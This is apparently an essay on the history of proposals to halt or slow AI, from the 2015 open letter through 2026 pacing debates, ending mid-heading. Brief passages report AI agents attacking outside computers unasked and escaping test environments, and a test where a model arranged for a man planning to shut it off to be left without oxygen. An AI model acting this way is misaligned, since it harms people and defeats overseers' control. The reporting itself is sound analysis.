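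Yudkowsky expected opponents of AI to be technophobes. In 2001 he thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that a group campaigning against the technology would confine itself to realistic dangers. Someone who expected this would not look for allies among such opponents. But there is little evidence that fear of being associated with cranks and extremists, or of being called a Luddite, changed anybody's mind.

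### The reasons that came first

The best-supported explanations are the difficulty of enforcement and the hope for a good AGI. Members of the community openly gave both reasons by 2002, before they had important friends in the industry, and were still giving them in 2014. Some evidence from the time also points to a wish to keep researchers' goodwill, but mostly as a reason for how members talked about safety. The ties to DeepMind came too late to have been a cause, and people have given them more weight in hindsight.

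The two main reasons, the difficulty of enforcing a ban and hope for a better plan, are harder to separate because they worked together. A ban with a small chance of success looks like a waste of time to someone who has a better plan. If enforcement had been the only obstacle, the community would probably have put more effort into studying it, as Shulman did. And members would not have needed to argue that a ban was impossible if hope had been their only reason.

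Yudkowsky's later change of mind supports this reading. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published to accompany their 2025 book, argues for halting the development of more capable AI, with exceptions for medical systems under proper oversight. Enforcement had become easier to imagine by then, because the most advanced AI depended on large numbers of specialised chips. But Yudkowsky had also lost nearly all hope that anyone would build a friendly superintelligence in time, and with no better plan left, he was willing to try restriction, which he had earlier called impossible.

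## How calls to halt AI returned, 2015–2026

In January 2015 Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hibbard and Yampolskiy signed an open letter about the future of AI that did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. The Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn had helped to found, issued the letter after a conference in Puerto Rico, and Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends more research on making AI systems do what people want, and names the end of disease and poverty as a possible benefit. On 15 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk gave $10 million for such research, almost six times what MIRI and the Oxford institute had together spent on AI safety in 2014.

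DeepMind's three founders signed the letter, as did the heads of Facebook's AI laboratory and the chip designer Nvidia. They would probably not have signed a call to limit their own work. Hibbard and Yampolskiy could sign because safety research did not conflict with the regulation they wanted. In July 2015 the institute published another letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, so it did not object to bans in general. In January 2017 it held a conference on AI at Asilomar, much as Barrat had suggested in 2013. The participants agreed that self-improving AI should be subject to strict safety measures, but they did not agree to halt any work on AI.

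### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

Katja Grace signed the 2015 letter as a MIRI researcher. In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, she complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed slowing it down without thinking about it. By her account, they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, and when that proved too hard, they still thought it delusional to ask other people not to build a dangerous one.

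Grace's definition of "slowing down" included cutting general funding for AI, moving researchers to safer projects, and halting some kinds of work until people were confident it was safe. She only tentatively favoured trying any of this. She was more confident that people should not demand far better odds from a political plan than from a technical one.

She collected the usual objections, starting with three from the blogger Scott Alexander. The first was that safety advocates would mostly slow down American companies, so more reckless ones elsewhere would win the race. The second was that agreement among all the world's governments seemed almost impossible, and the third was that campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends at AI companies whose goodwill was useful. Other people had told her that regulators would not understand the technology, or that safety research works best just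 before dangerous AI arrives, so delaying earlier is worth little.

Grace also suspected motives that people were less willing to defend. Some hoped AGI would arrive in time to save their own lives, and some disliked appearing to side with Luddites. Others found the work of creating a mind too interesting to oppose, or associated slowing AI with sabotage and terrorism. She thought many also treated a temporary delay as no delay at all.

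Her main reply was that societies often hold back valuable technologies. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone people, even in countries that have signed no agreement about it. She thought the economic pressure behind new technology was weaker than people assumed. She pointed out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

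These examples show that valuable research does not always go ahead, but it was easier to stop than AGI research would be. A country that refuses to clone people does not fear being conquered by a rival that does, and no company in 2022 stood to earn billions from cloning. The vaccine ban also relied on drug companies needing a regulator's permission, which AI companies did not need.

Grace had a better answer to the worry about ignorant regulators. Speeding up a particular technology requires understanding it, but bad rules slow things down every day, usually by accident. Yudkowsky's old complaint that officials cannot recognise a safe design therefore does not count against a general slowdown. Who is slowed still matters, because clumsy rules might burden companies that admit to building AGI and miss others that call the same work something else.

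Grace also questioned how people used the word "we". In 2001 Yudkowsky had mocked Joy for writing as if humanity could make decisions like one person. Grace thought his successors made the opposite mistake by considering only what the United States or the AI safety community could do. She argued that if safety researchers would lose friends in the industry by campaigning, someone without such friends could do it. She didn't think it was Luddite to refuse a machine that would probably destroy the world, and compared it to refusing radioactive toothpaste.

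### When it makes sense to race

The most common objection was the arms race, and Grace examined it with some simple games. Two sides each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes all ten of the other's units. She then adds a chance that any building destroys everything both sides own. Her rules give these average results for one side:

| What the two sides do | No risk of destruction | 50% risk | Certain destruction |
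|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If building AGI carries no risk of destruction, the two sides face the prisoner's dilemma that James Miller had described, and both build. If destruction is certain, building is always worse than refraining. If the risk is 50%, each side should do whatever the other does, so two sides that trust each other can both safely refrain.

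Under the same rules, a side should always build if the risk is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Grace stressed that her numbers were invented, and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the price of the research. If that loss were 100 units instead of ten, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. But the upper figure would stay at 90%, so a side that is sure its rival is building should still build at any risk below that. This is partly because a second builder adds no danger in the game, an assumption that is doubtful if racing makes both sides careless.

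The games therefore give much stronger support to an agreement that each side can check than to stopping alone. A more detailed model by Grace gives more support to unilateral caution. In one example, the rival spends nothing on safety, but half of the careful side's safety work also makes the rival's machine safer. The careful side does best by giving up the race and working only on safety, even though an unsafe machine has just a 7% chance of causing doom.

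### Six months, or indefinitely

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published the letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, all of whom had signed the milder 2015 letter.

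No leading laboratory agreed to pause. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. The AI researcher Andrew Ng called the pause a terrible idea and said only governments could enforce one. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues objected that the letter focused on imaginary future machines and neglected harm companies were already causing.

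Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave another reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He argued that the models of the day could not deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, and he compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

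This is a fair objection to a pause meant only for laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to work out how to verify an agreement. That work takes years and does not require a dangerous model. Amodei himself now says verification is one of the main difficulties of slowing down together with China.

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it. On 29 March he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down large clusters of AI chips and ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for militaries. He wanted them to track every advanced chip sold, cap the computing power used to train any system, and lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

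He had quickly changed his mind about what was worth proposing. Grace's essay quotes him writing in 2022 that people could not simply decide not to build AGI "because GPUs are everywhere" (GPUs are the chips that most AI runs on). He thought restraint by the leading companies would only postpone disaster unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Less than a year later he asked for something very close to that worldwide stop, though he did not claim it had become likely.

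The sentence about air strikes attracted most of the attention, and some critics accused him of inciting violence. He answered that he meant states enforcing a treaty. Bostrom had made a similar proposal for nanotechnology in 2002, but it drew little attention, perhaps because there were no molecular assemblers to attack.

The US government's first response was much milder. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations but did not limit those runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

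### Organisations that wanted a halt

The early advocates of restriction had no organisation to join. In the spring of 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI, which asks for a treaty to stop training the most powerful systems until the public has agreed to them and developers can show they are safe. Its first protest, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels that May, drew only a handful of people. Members of StopAI, a later and smaller American group, wanted a permanent ban and blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices.

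MIRI, which had originally planned to build a superintelligence, also turned to advocacy. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research it had focused on for two decades. Its leaders had concluded that researchers were very unlikely to work out how to control superintelligence in time. They hoped to persuade the major powers to halt progress towards it, though they did not think they were likely to succeed.

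In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that engineers grow modern AI by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, rather than writing its goals. They say a superintelligence made this way would pursue goals nobody intended and be powerful enough to achieve them. They tentatively propose that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI methods be illegal.

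The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that the book relies on a sudden jump from weak AI to overwhelming AI. If progress is more gradual, people can learn from systems that are dangerous but not yet unbeatable, and use them to help control later ones. This is a serious objection to the certainty in the book's title, but a weaker one to a halt, because learning from dangerous systems also works better when developers have time to do it.

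The next month the Future of Life Institute released its third major letter on advanced AI, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The institute said the ban should last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. By late 2026 about 134,000 people had signed, among them Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

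Unlike the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, the ban proposed in the 2025 statement has no fixed end. But it is also narrower, applying only to superintelligence, so companies could keep training models more powerful than GPT-4. The statement does not define the point at which they would have to stop.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

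Reason states its objection to the bill in its title. A law against superintelligence alone would take effect only after someone had built it, so the law has to forbid some earlier step. By 2026, developers had already taken many of the steps that earlier writers would have chosen to forbid. Drexler had warned in 1986 that negotiators would find no natural place to stop. Supporters of the bill could accept that it covers existing systems, but they would then have to persuade people to give up products they already used.

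### Threats and violence

Some opponents of AI turned to threats and attacks. On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Altman's house. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026) reported that prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson. Officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. The man pleaded not guilty. On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed" and that he had come to warn someone. That month another man allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic's employees.

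Vandals attacked a laboratory too. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reported in September on graffiti that urged people to burn data centres.

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat from one of StopAI's founders. *Wired* and other outlets reported at the time that, according to StopAI, he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The group warned the police and the AI companies about him and restated its commitment to nonviolence.

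The group continued to break the law in other ways. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for locking OpenAI's doors during a protest, the first person jailed for such a protest according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). Blocking a door is much less serious than throwing a firebomb, but an office worker who finds the doors locked may not know whether the people outside are violent.

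Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported the view that companies add to the danger of violence by describing AI as disruptive and inevitable, which can make people desperate. This is plausible but hard to test, because almost no one who hears that AI is inevitable becomes violent. Violence is also a poor way to stop AI, because a company can replace its chief executive, and campaigners for a treaty need the support of legislators, who would not want to be associated with a bomber.

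### The companies ask for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies took up part of the argument in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatories. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control, and it argued that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing such work. They wanted the option of a slowdown but did not ask anyone to begin one.

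The number later grew to 1,386. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, added in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the plan works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

Amodei called for an actual slowdown on 12 September. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. All four of the biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Three days later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that politicians were not hurrying to follow.

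On 30 November Amodei set out what a law might contain. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced work in general. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, and had already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases.

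Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits, especially in medicine, and believes careful developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first two reasons resemble those the risk community gave before 2015. The third matters most, because neither the benefits nor the lead over China would be worth much if nobody could control the machine. But a promise to stop if Anthropic changes its mind leaves the judgement to a company that would lose enormously by stopping. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training is a better safeguard.

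According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in one respect on the same day, proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. In 2001, de Garis had imagined the United Nations setting a cap of this kind, and had expected it to fail. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether.

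### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use the rules to keep out competitors. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can spread over one family of models but which would be ruinous for the many small custom models other businesses make.

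He has a point about incentives. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would let the leading developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a rival might resent. But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and lawmakers could exempt small models by applying the rules only above a certain amount of computing power. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can be dangerous, particularly ones that anybody can download and alter. If so, an exemption would save small businesses money but reduce safety somewhat.

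The charge of capture also does not explain why PauseAI and MIRI, which sell no models, wanted stricter rules. And the companies had captured little by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. They had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law.

### How much time it would buy

People who wanted a real halt complained that Amodei's plan would hardly slow anything down. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a research group, called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Six weeks is a large part of one company's lead, but its competitors keep working, and its own researchers keep working on smaller projects.

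The proposed waiting period would achieve more if every company had to observe it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the waiting period using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, whereas Amodei had hoped for "even an extra year or two". The delay adds up over several generations of AI models, but each wait delays progress by less than its full length because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

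*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed limiting the share of a company's computing power that it spends on making AI more capable. Auditors would check how each company used its chips. In the paper's example, the share falls from 64% to 19%, and the company uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Companies could keep much of their income under such a cap, which might make it easier to accept than a ban. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they would all be wrong if the model misjudged how much AI speeds up research.

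The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought AI developers should halt rather than slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he had likened Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he changed the figure to 85. The comparison is apt if nobody can see the edge, but Amodei thinks developers can see more as they go, because they learn things from today's models that they could not learn from weaker ones.

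Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long the safety work will take, and this largely explains their disagreement about China. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and American companies might gain that much time without losing their lead. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, far longer than the lead, so only an agreement with China could provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without letting the United States fall behind. The pause would give up some of the lead before China had promised anything, but the plan would at least test whether an agreement is possible.

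## How the early advocates look since 2023

Lifland wants a pause so that governments can negotiate, but Roman Yampolskiy now thinks no pause is enough. On 1 September 2026, he told the podcast The Great Simplification that people should permanently ban general superintelligence. He would still allow narrow AI, including programs far better than people at a single job, such as working out how proteins fold.

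### From review boards to a permanent ban

Yampolskiy said it took him almost a decade to conclude that nobody would ever control a superintelligence. In 2024 he published *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, and in the interview he explained how the three adjectives are connected. Engineers make an ordinary program safe by thinking of ways it could fail and testing each one. For example, they can check that a flight-booking program never has a traveller leave after the date he needs to arrive. They cannot do this for a machine that discovers new physics, because nobody can list its discoveries in advance. Looking inside the machine does not help much either, because a neural network is a huge table of numbers, and someone who has worked out what one of them does still knows little about the whole.

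In April 2023 he had been more resigned. Issuu's *Despite Doomsday Warnings* quotes him as saying that a moratorium would be the smart choice but that economic incentives ruled it out. He also doubted that laws would help, since people still made viruses and spam even though they were illegal. By 2026 he was a little more hopeful about politics, because the US government had banned a few models and the heads of some leading laboratories seemed open to pausing. He thought the American and Chinese governments could make every laboratory stop at once, and that leaders who want to keep power should see that they would lose it to a machine more capable than all of humanity. But that argument would persuade only leaders who already believe the machine would be uncontrollable, since a leader who expects it to obey has a strong reason to build it first.

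Yampolskiy is best known for estimating a 99.99% chance of AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists his estimate beside Musk's 20%, Amodei's 10% to 25% and Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

The figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Some people count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Yampolskiy's figure also assumes that somebody builds a general superintelligence. He told The Great Simplification that the number just reflects his belief that controlling one is impossible, and compared it to the zero chance most people would give a perpetual motion machine. On that reading, if the chance of anyone building a superintelligence were 50%, his overall estimate would also be about 50%.

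The comparison with perpetual motion makes Yampolskiy's case look stronger than it is. Perpetual motion would break laws of physics that people have tested since the nineteenth century, and no similarly established law rules out controlling a machine smarter than us. Yampolskiy also requires that the machine never make a mistake, which is stricter than survival requires, because people recover from most mistakes. He could answer that a superintelligence might leave no chance to recover from a serious one. If control is impossible, a pause for safety research only postpones the same decision. But a permanent ban would give up the benefits of superintelligence when a temporary one might have been enough, if control is merely unsolved.

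### Barrat, McKibben and the others

James Barrat has also become stricter. His second book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion*, came out in 2025. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the book, he asks for strong oversight, regulation and transparency, not much more than he wanted in 2013. But on 12 May 2026 a radio host asked him whether the first step should be to stop AI immediately. According to WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), Barrat said yes, and that he had "no reservation about saying let's just unplug it". He thought it was "practically too late", and said he had stopped trying to be measured because nobody with the power to change course was doing anything.

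Barrat wants to stop everything until inspectors can enter AI companies the way the International Atomic Energy Agency enters nuclear plants. The agency mainly checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. National governments license their own reactors, although Barrat told listeners that a country needs the agency's approval before it builds a power station. A body that could refuse permission to build an AI would be much more powerful than the agency he takes as his model.

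He thinks recent experiments confirm Omohundro's theory that AI will try to protect itself. In one that he described, researchers wrote a fictional scenario to see whether a model would harm a man who planned to switch it off, and the model arranged for him to be left without oxygen. The test doesn't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use, but it does weaken Gary Marcus's 2013 objection that existing AI showed no tendency to protect itself.

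Bill McKibben's reasons have hardly changed since *Enough*. On the day the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause began to circulate, he wrote in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* that "humans are good enough" and that people should try to shut the technology down before it does deep damage. He added that people can solve their problems without a new form of intelligence, even if it takes longer, and that only a small group of shareholders gains from being first.

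In February 2026 he supported a more concrete measure, a pause in building data centres, in a column reprinted in QOSHE's *Why Pausing the Data Center Buildout Is the (Humanly) Intelligent Choice* (2026). He began by asking how much demand for AI there will really be. Like Berglas's limit on processors, such a pause would restrict AI by restricting hardware. It would be much easier to carry out, because a local council can refuse planning permission for a building but cannot inspect every computer. Yampolskiy said he was happy to see people oppose data centres, although their reasons were completely different from his. He doubted that their opposition would stop AI, since plenty of other places would welcome the jobs.

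Bill Joy has not become a campaigner. *Laude × CSGE*, a Lifeboat Foundation notice of his talk on fifty years of computing, describes him as an investor in an AI company and its unpaid adviser. This is consistent with his essay as long as the company does nothing dangerous, but he didn't make clear in the essay which AI research he considered dangerous.

Hugo de Garis is still divided over superhuman AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarises a 90-minute interview in which he admires its grandeur and recognises that it might end humanity. Current AI systems impress him so much that he treats them almost as intellectual companions, but he doubts that people can guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves. Lifeboat Foundation's *Hugo de Garis — AI, Species Dominance and Our Cybernetic Future* reports that he advises people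 to merge with the machines to stay relevant, although in 2008 he warned that people who did so would make the conflict worse.

Mark Gubrud has had little reward for naming the field. AI and Faith's *The Man Who Invented AGI and the Tower We're Still Building* quotes him telling *Wired* that at 66 he had no job or money and that his doctorate was worthless.

### What others have made of them

That essay presents Gubrud as an ignored prophet. According to AI and Faith, he coined "AGI" to highlight the danger of creating minds that people could not control, and he diagnosed a "Babel problem", humanity's inability to act together. The second idea is close to his 1997 paper, which called for a common security system because rival states could not trust one another. The first is misleading. It attributes to Gubrud the fear that is now most common, but he was mainly afraid of machines that would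 obey. The essay leaves out that fear, even though it made his paper unusual.

Joy has been reassessed more harshly. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, written shortly after Vernor Vinge's death in March 2024, Pethokoukis said that Joy's essay was not prescient. He wrote that self-copying nanomachines were still science fiction, that gene editing looked more promising than frightening, and that AI had only recently become powerful enough for a serious debate about whether the future needs people, at least as workers.

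Pethokoukis also suspects that the essay did harm. The US government's nanotechnology programme never pursued the molecular machines Drexler had imagined, possibly because of the dangers Joy described. Pethokoukis quotes an estimate by Eli Dourado that if such machines had even a 1% chance of doubling the world economy, getting them a year earlier would be worth about a trillion dollars. The arithmetic is right, since the world produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, but the 1% is a guess.

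These two complaints are hard to reconcile. Joy deprived the world of nothing if the machines were never feasible, and if they were feasible but he frightened people away from them, their absence does not show that he was wrong. There is also little evidence that he frightened people away. President Clinton announced the nanotechnology programme in January 2000, about three months before the essay appeared, and many scientists doubted Drexler's machines for technical reasons.

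De Garis attracts readers who think the war he predicted is already approaching. joebot.xyz's *Countdown to Gigadeath* suggests that he may matter most for his influence on Chinese technology, because he ran a laboratory at Xiamen University, though it acknowledges that nobody knows how much knowledge he passed on. His project there was modest and used evolved circuits, a method that has little to do with the language models Chinese companies now build, so his influence was probably small.

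The same article has better evidence that some people hold the view de Garis called Cosmist. It quotes Huang Tiejun, dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who told a conference that humans evolve too slowly and that superintelligence "will happen sooner or later, so why wait?"

### Where today's campaigners got their case

Most of the people who now ask for a halt seem to have reached that position without help from Joy, Gubrud or Berglas. The evidence is thin, but most of it suggests that their fears came from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel 2026) gives newcomers a short history of the worry, starting with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which packaged arguments that Yudkowsky and others had been making for years, and continuing with Yudkowsky's 2025 book. Goertzel has worked on AGI since before it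 had the name and thinks the 2025 book's thesis "extremely incorrect", so he has no reason to flatter Yudkowsky.

Barrat likewise told WXXI that most of the ideas in *Our Final Invention* did not originate with him, and credited Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, cites Gubrud's paper in a footnote to one of its documents. The citation appears next to references to companies that say they want to build AGI, so METR is probably citing the paper for the term "AGI" and not for his arms control proposals.

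The main case for a halt came from people who had rejected one for years and changed their minds without changing their argument about the danger. This makes it hard to credit the early advocates with the later campaigns, though Yampolskiy, McKibben and Barrat now support some kind of halt themselves. It also means that each group's conclusions give some independent support to the other's. For example, Hibbard in 2003 and Yudkowsky in 2023 both settled on limiting large collections of chips, although Yudkowsky had dismissed regulation when Hibbard proposed it.

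### The forecasts against the record

| Writer | Forecast or proposal | Record by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis | Politics splits over whether to build superhuman machines | Campaigns and a bill for a ban, but no major party formed around the question | Undecided |
| De Garis | Rivalry between the US and China keeps research going | Opponents of a halt regularly cite it | Borne out |
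| De Garis | Attacks on the industry, then a war that kills billions | Threats, vandalism and an attempted firebombing, but no war | Undecided |
| De Garis | One bit per atom by about 2020 | Only in a laboratory | Failed |
| Gubrud | States compete to gain military power from AI | They do, but companies lead the research | Borne out |
| Joy | Computers a million times as powerful as a PC of 2000 by about 2030 | One AI chip reached this level in 2022 | Borne out |
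| Hibbard | Companies and governments own the most powerful AI, on computers costing billions | Mostly companies do | Borne out |
| Berglas | Slow hardware seldom holds back AI research | The leading systems need enormous numbers of chips | Failed |
| Berglas and Branwen | Governments can restrict computing power through chip makers | US export controls limit China's supply | Borne out |
| Barrat | A government agency leads the way to AGI | Private companies lead | Failed |
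| Yampolskiy | AI escapes from confinement | Agents got out of test environments in 2026 | Borne out |
| Yampolskiy | Expert boards that can forbid AGI research | Amodei has proposed audits and a government power to block training, but Congress has passed no such law | Undecided |

De Garis's political forecast is the hardest to judge. People now argue about whether anyone should build superintelligence, but they have not divided into his camps. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) sorts opinion into "boomers", who doubt that AI will surpass human control, "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "groomers", who think AGI is unstoppable but that careful preparation could make it a blessing. De Garis's scheme has no place for boomers, because he assumed that everyone would come to believe in artilects. Many opponents of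 data centres are not Terrans, because they have no opinion about superintelligence. Those who are worried about their electricity bills would probably stop protesting if the bills went down.

The violence of 2026 resembles the early part of Hugo de Garis's story, in which assassins kill the heads of AI companies. But the attackers were few, and such attacks can happen without leading to war. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, he expects the war in the second half of the century, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

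De Garis's hardware forecast mostly failed. In 2017 researchers at IBM stored one bit on a single atom, but they needed a special microscope and temperatures a few degrees above absolute zero. An ordinary hard disk still uses something like hundreds of thousands of atoms per bit. He also expected engineers to need a detailed understanding of the brain's circuits, but they built today's AI without it. He was right that they would get results from machines they did not understand.

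Joy's forecast about computing power came true early. A personal computer of 2000 performed about 10^9 operations a second, so a machine a million times as powerful would perform 10^15. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, reaches roughly that speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The chip costs far more than a personal computer, and training a leading model takes more than one.

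The entry in Gubrud's row depends on what counts as an arms race. The phrase is common, as in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (Forster, 2026), but the defence analyst Paul Scharre rejects it. He told Rodriguez that AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget, and that the real competition is over which armed forces can learn to use the technology. That share comes to under $10 billion a year, a small fraction of what the largest technology companies spend on AI. Gubrud expected governments to build the technology, but companies are building it as they race for customers, and governments are competing to use it.

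Barrat admits he made the same mistake. He told WXXI that he had expected an organisation like the US National Security Agency to build AGI first, because of its $50 billion secret budget. The error matters for restriction because companies should be easier to regulate than secret government laboratories, which would be very hard to inspect. Companies publish accounts, sell products and have to obey the law of the country they work in.

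Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that OpenAI's runaway agents were evidence that his predictions from 2012 had been "spot on". The agents did show that confinement can fail, though he had expected it to hold longer against machines this weak. Developers used to test a system before deciding whether to release it, but the new lesson he drew was that a system that can escape is already dangerous during the test.

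### Chips as a test of Berglas and Branwen

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the machinery for making them. This was the first serious attempt to hold back AI by limiting computing power. It depended on there being very few companies that can make advanced chips, which Branwen had pointed out ten years earlier. There are even fewer now. Three companies make nearly all the most advanced processors, and they rely on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns.

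The controls have not stopped China from developing AI, but they have made the best chips harder for Chinese companies to get. Even with a great deal of money, the Chinese government has not been able to get as many chips as it wants.

Berglas gave up on hardware limits too early, but the export controls test only part of his idea. He wanted to limit everyone's computers, whereas the US government limited China's while American companies bought as many chips as they could. A country that restricts a rival's chips to win a race may not accept limits on its own to end it. Governments may also loosen controls under commercial pressure. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a better chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

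Hibbard's 2003 guess at a limit, 10^15 operations a second, is about what one H100 performs now. Yudkowsky and Soares would let anyone own eight chips without monitoring, which together perform roughly 10^16 operations a second, only about ten times Hibbard's limit.

Both numbers could still be wrong, since Hibbard was guessing how much power intelligence takes, and large clusters have run for years without producing a superintelligence. But their near-agreement means his rule would have covered today's leading AI projects by a wide margin. It would also have covered many thousands of universities and businesses that own a few AI chips for ordinary work, so his plan for case-by-case exemptions would have needed an enormous staff. His idea of building enforcement into the chips has also returned. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require exported AI chips to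 have a way to verify their location.

### Auditors instead of boards

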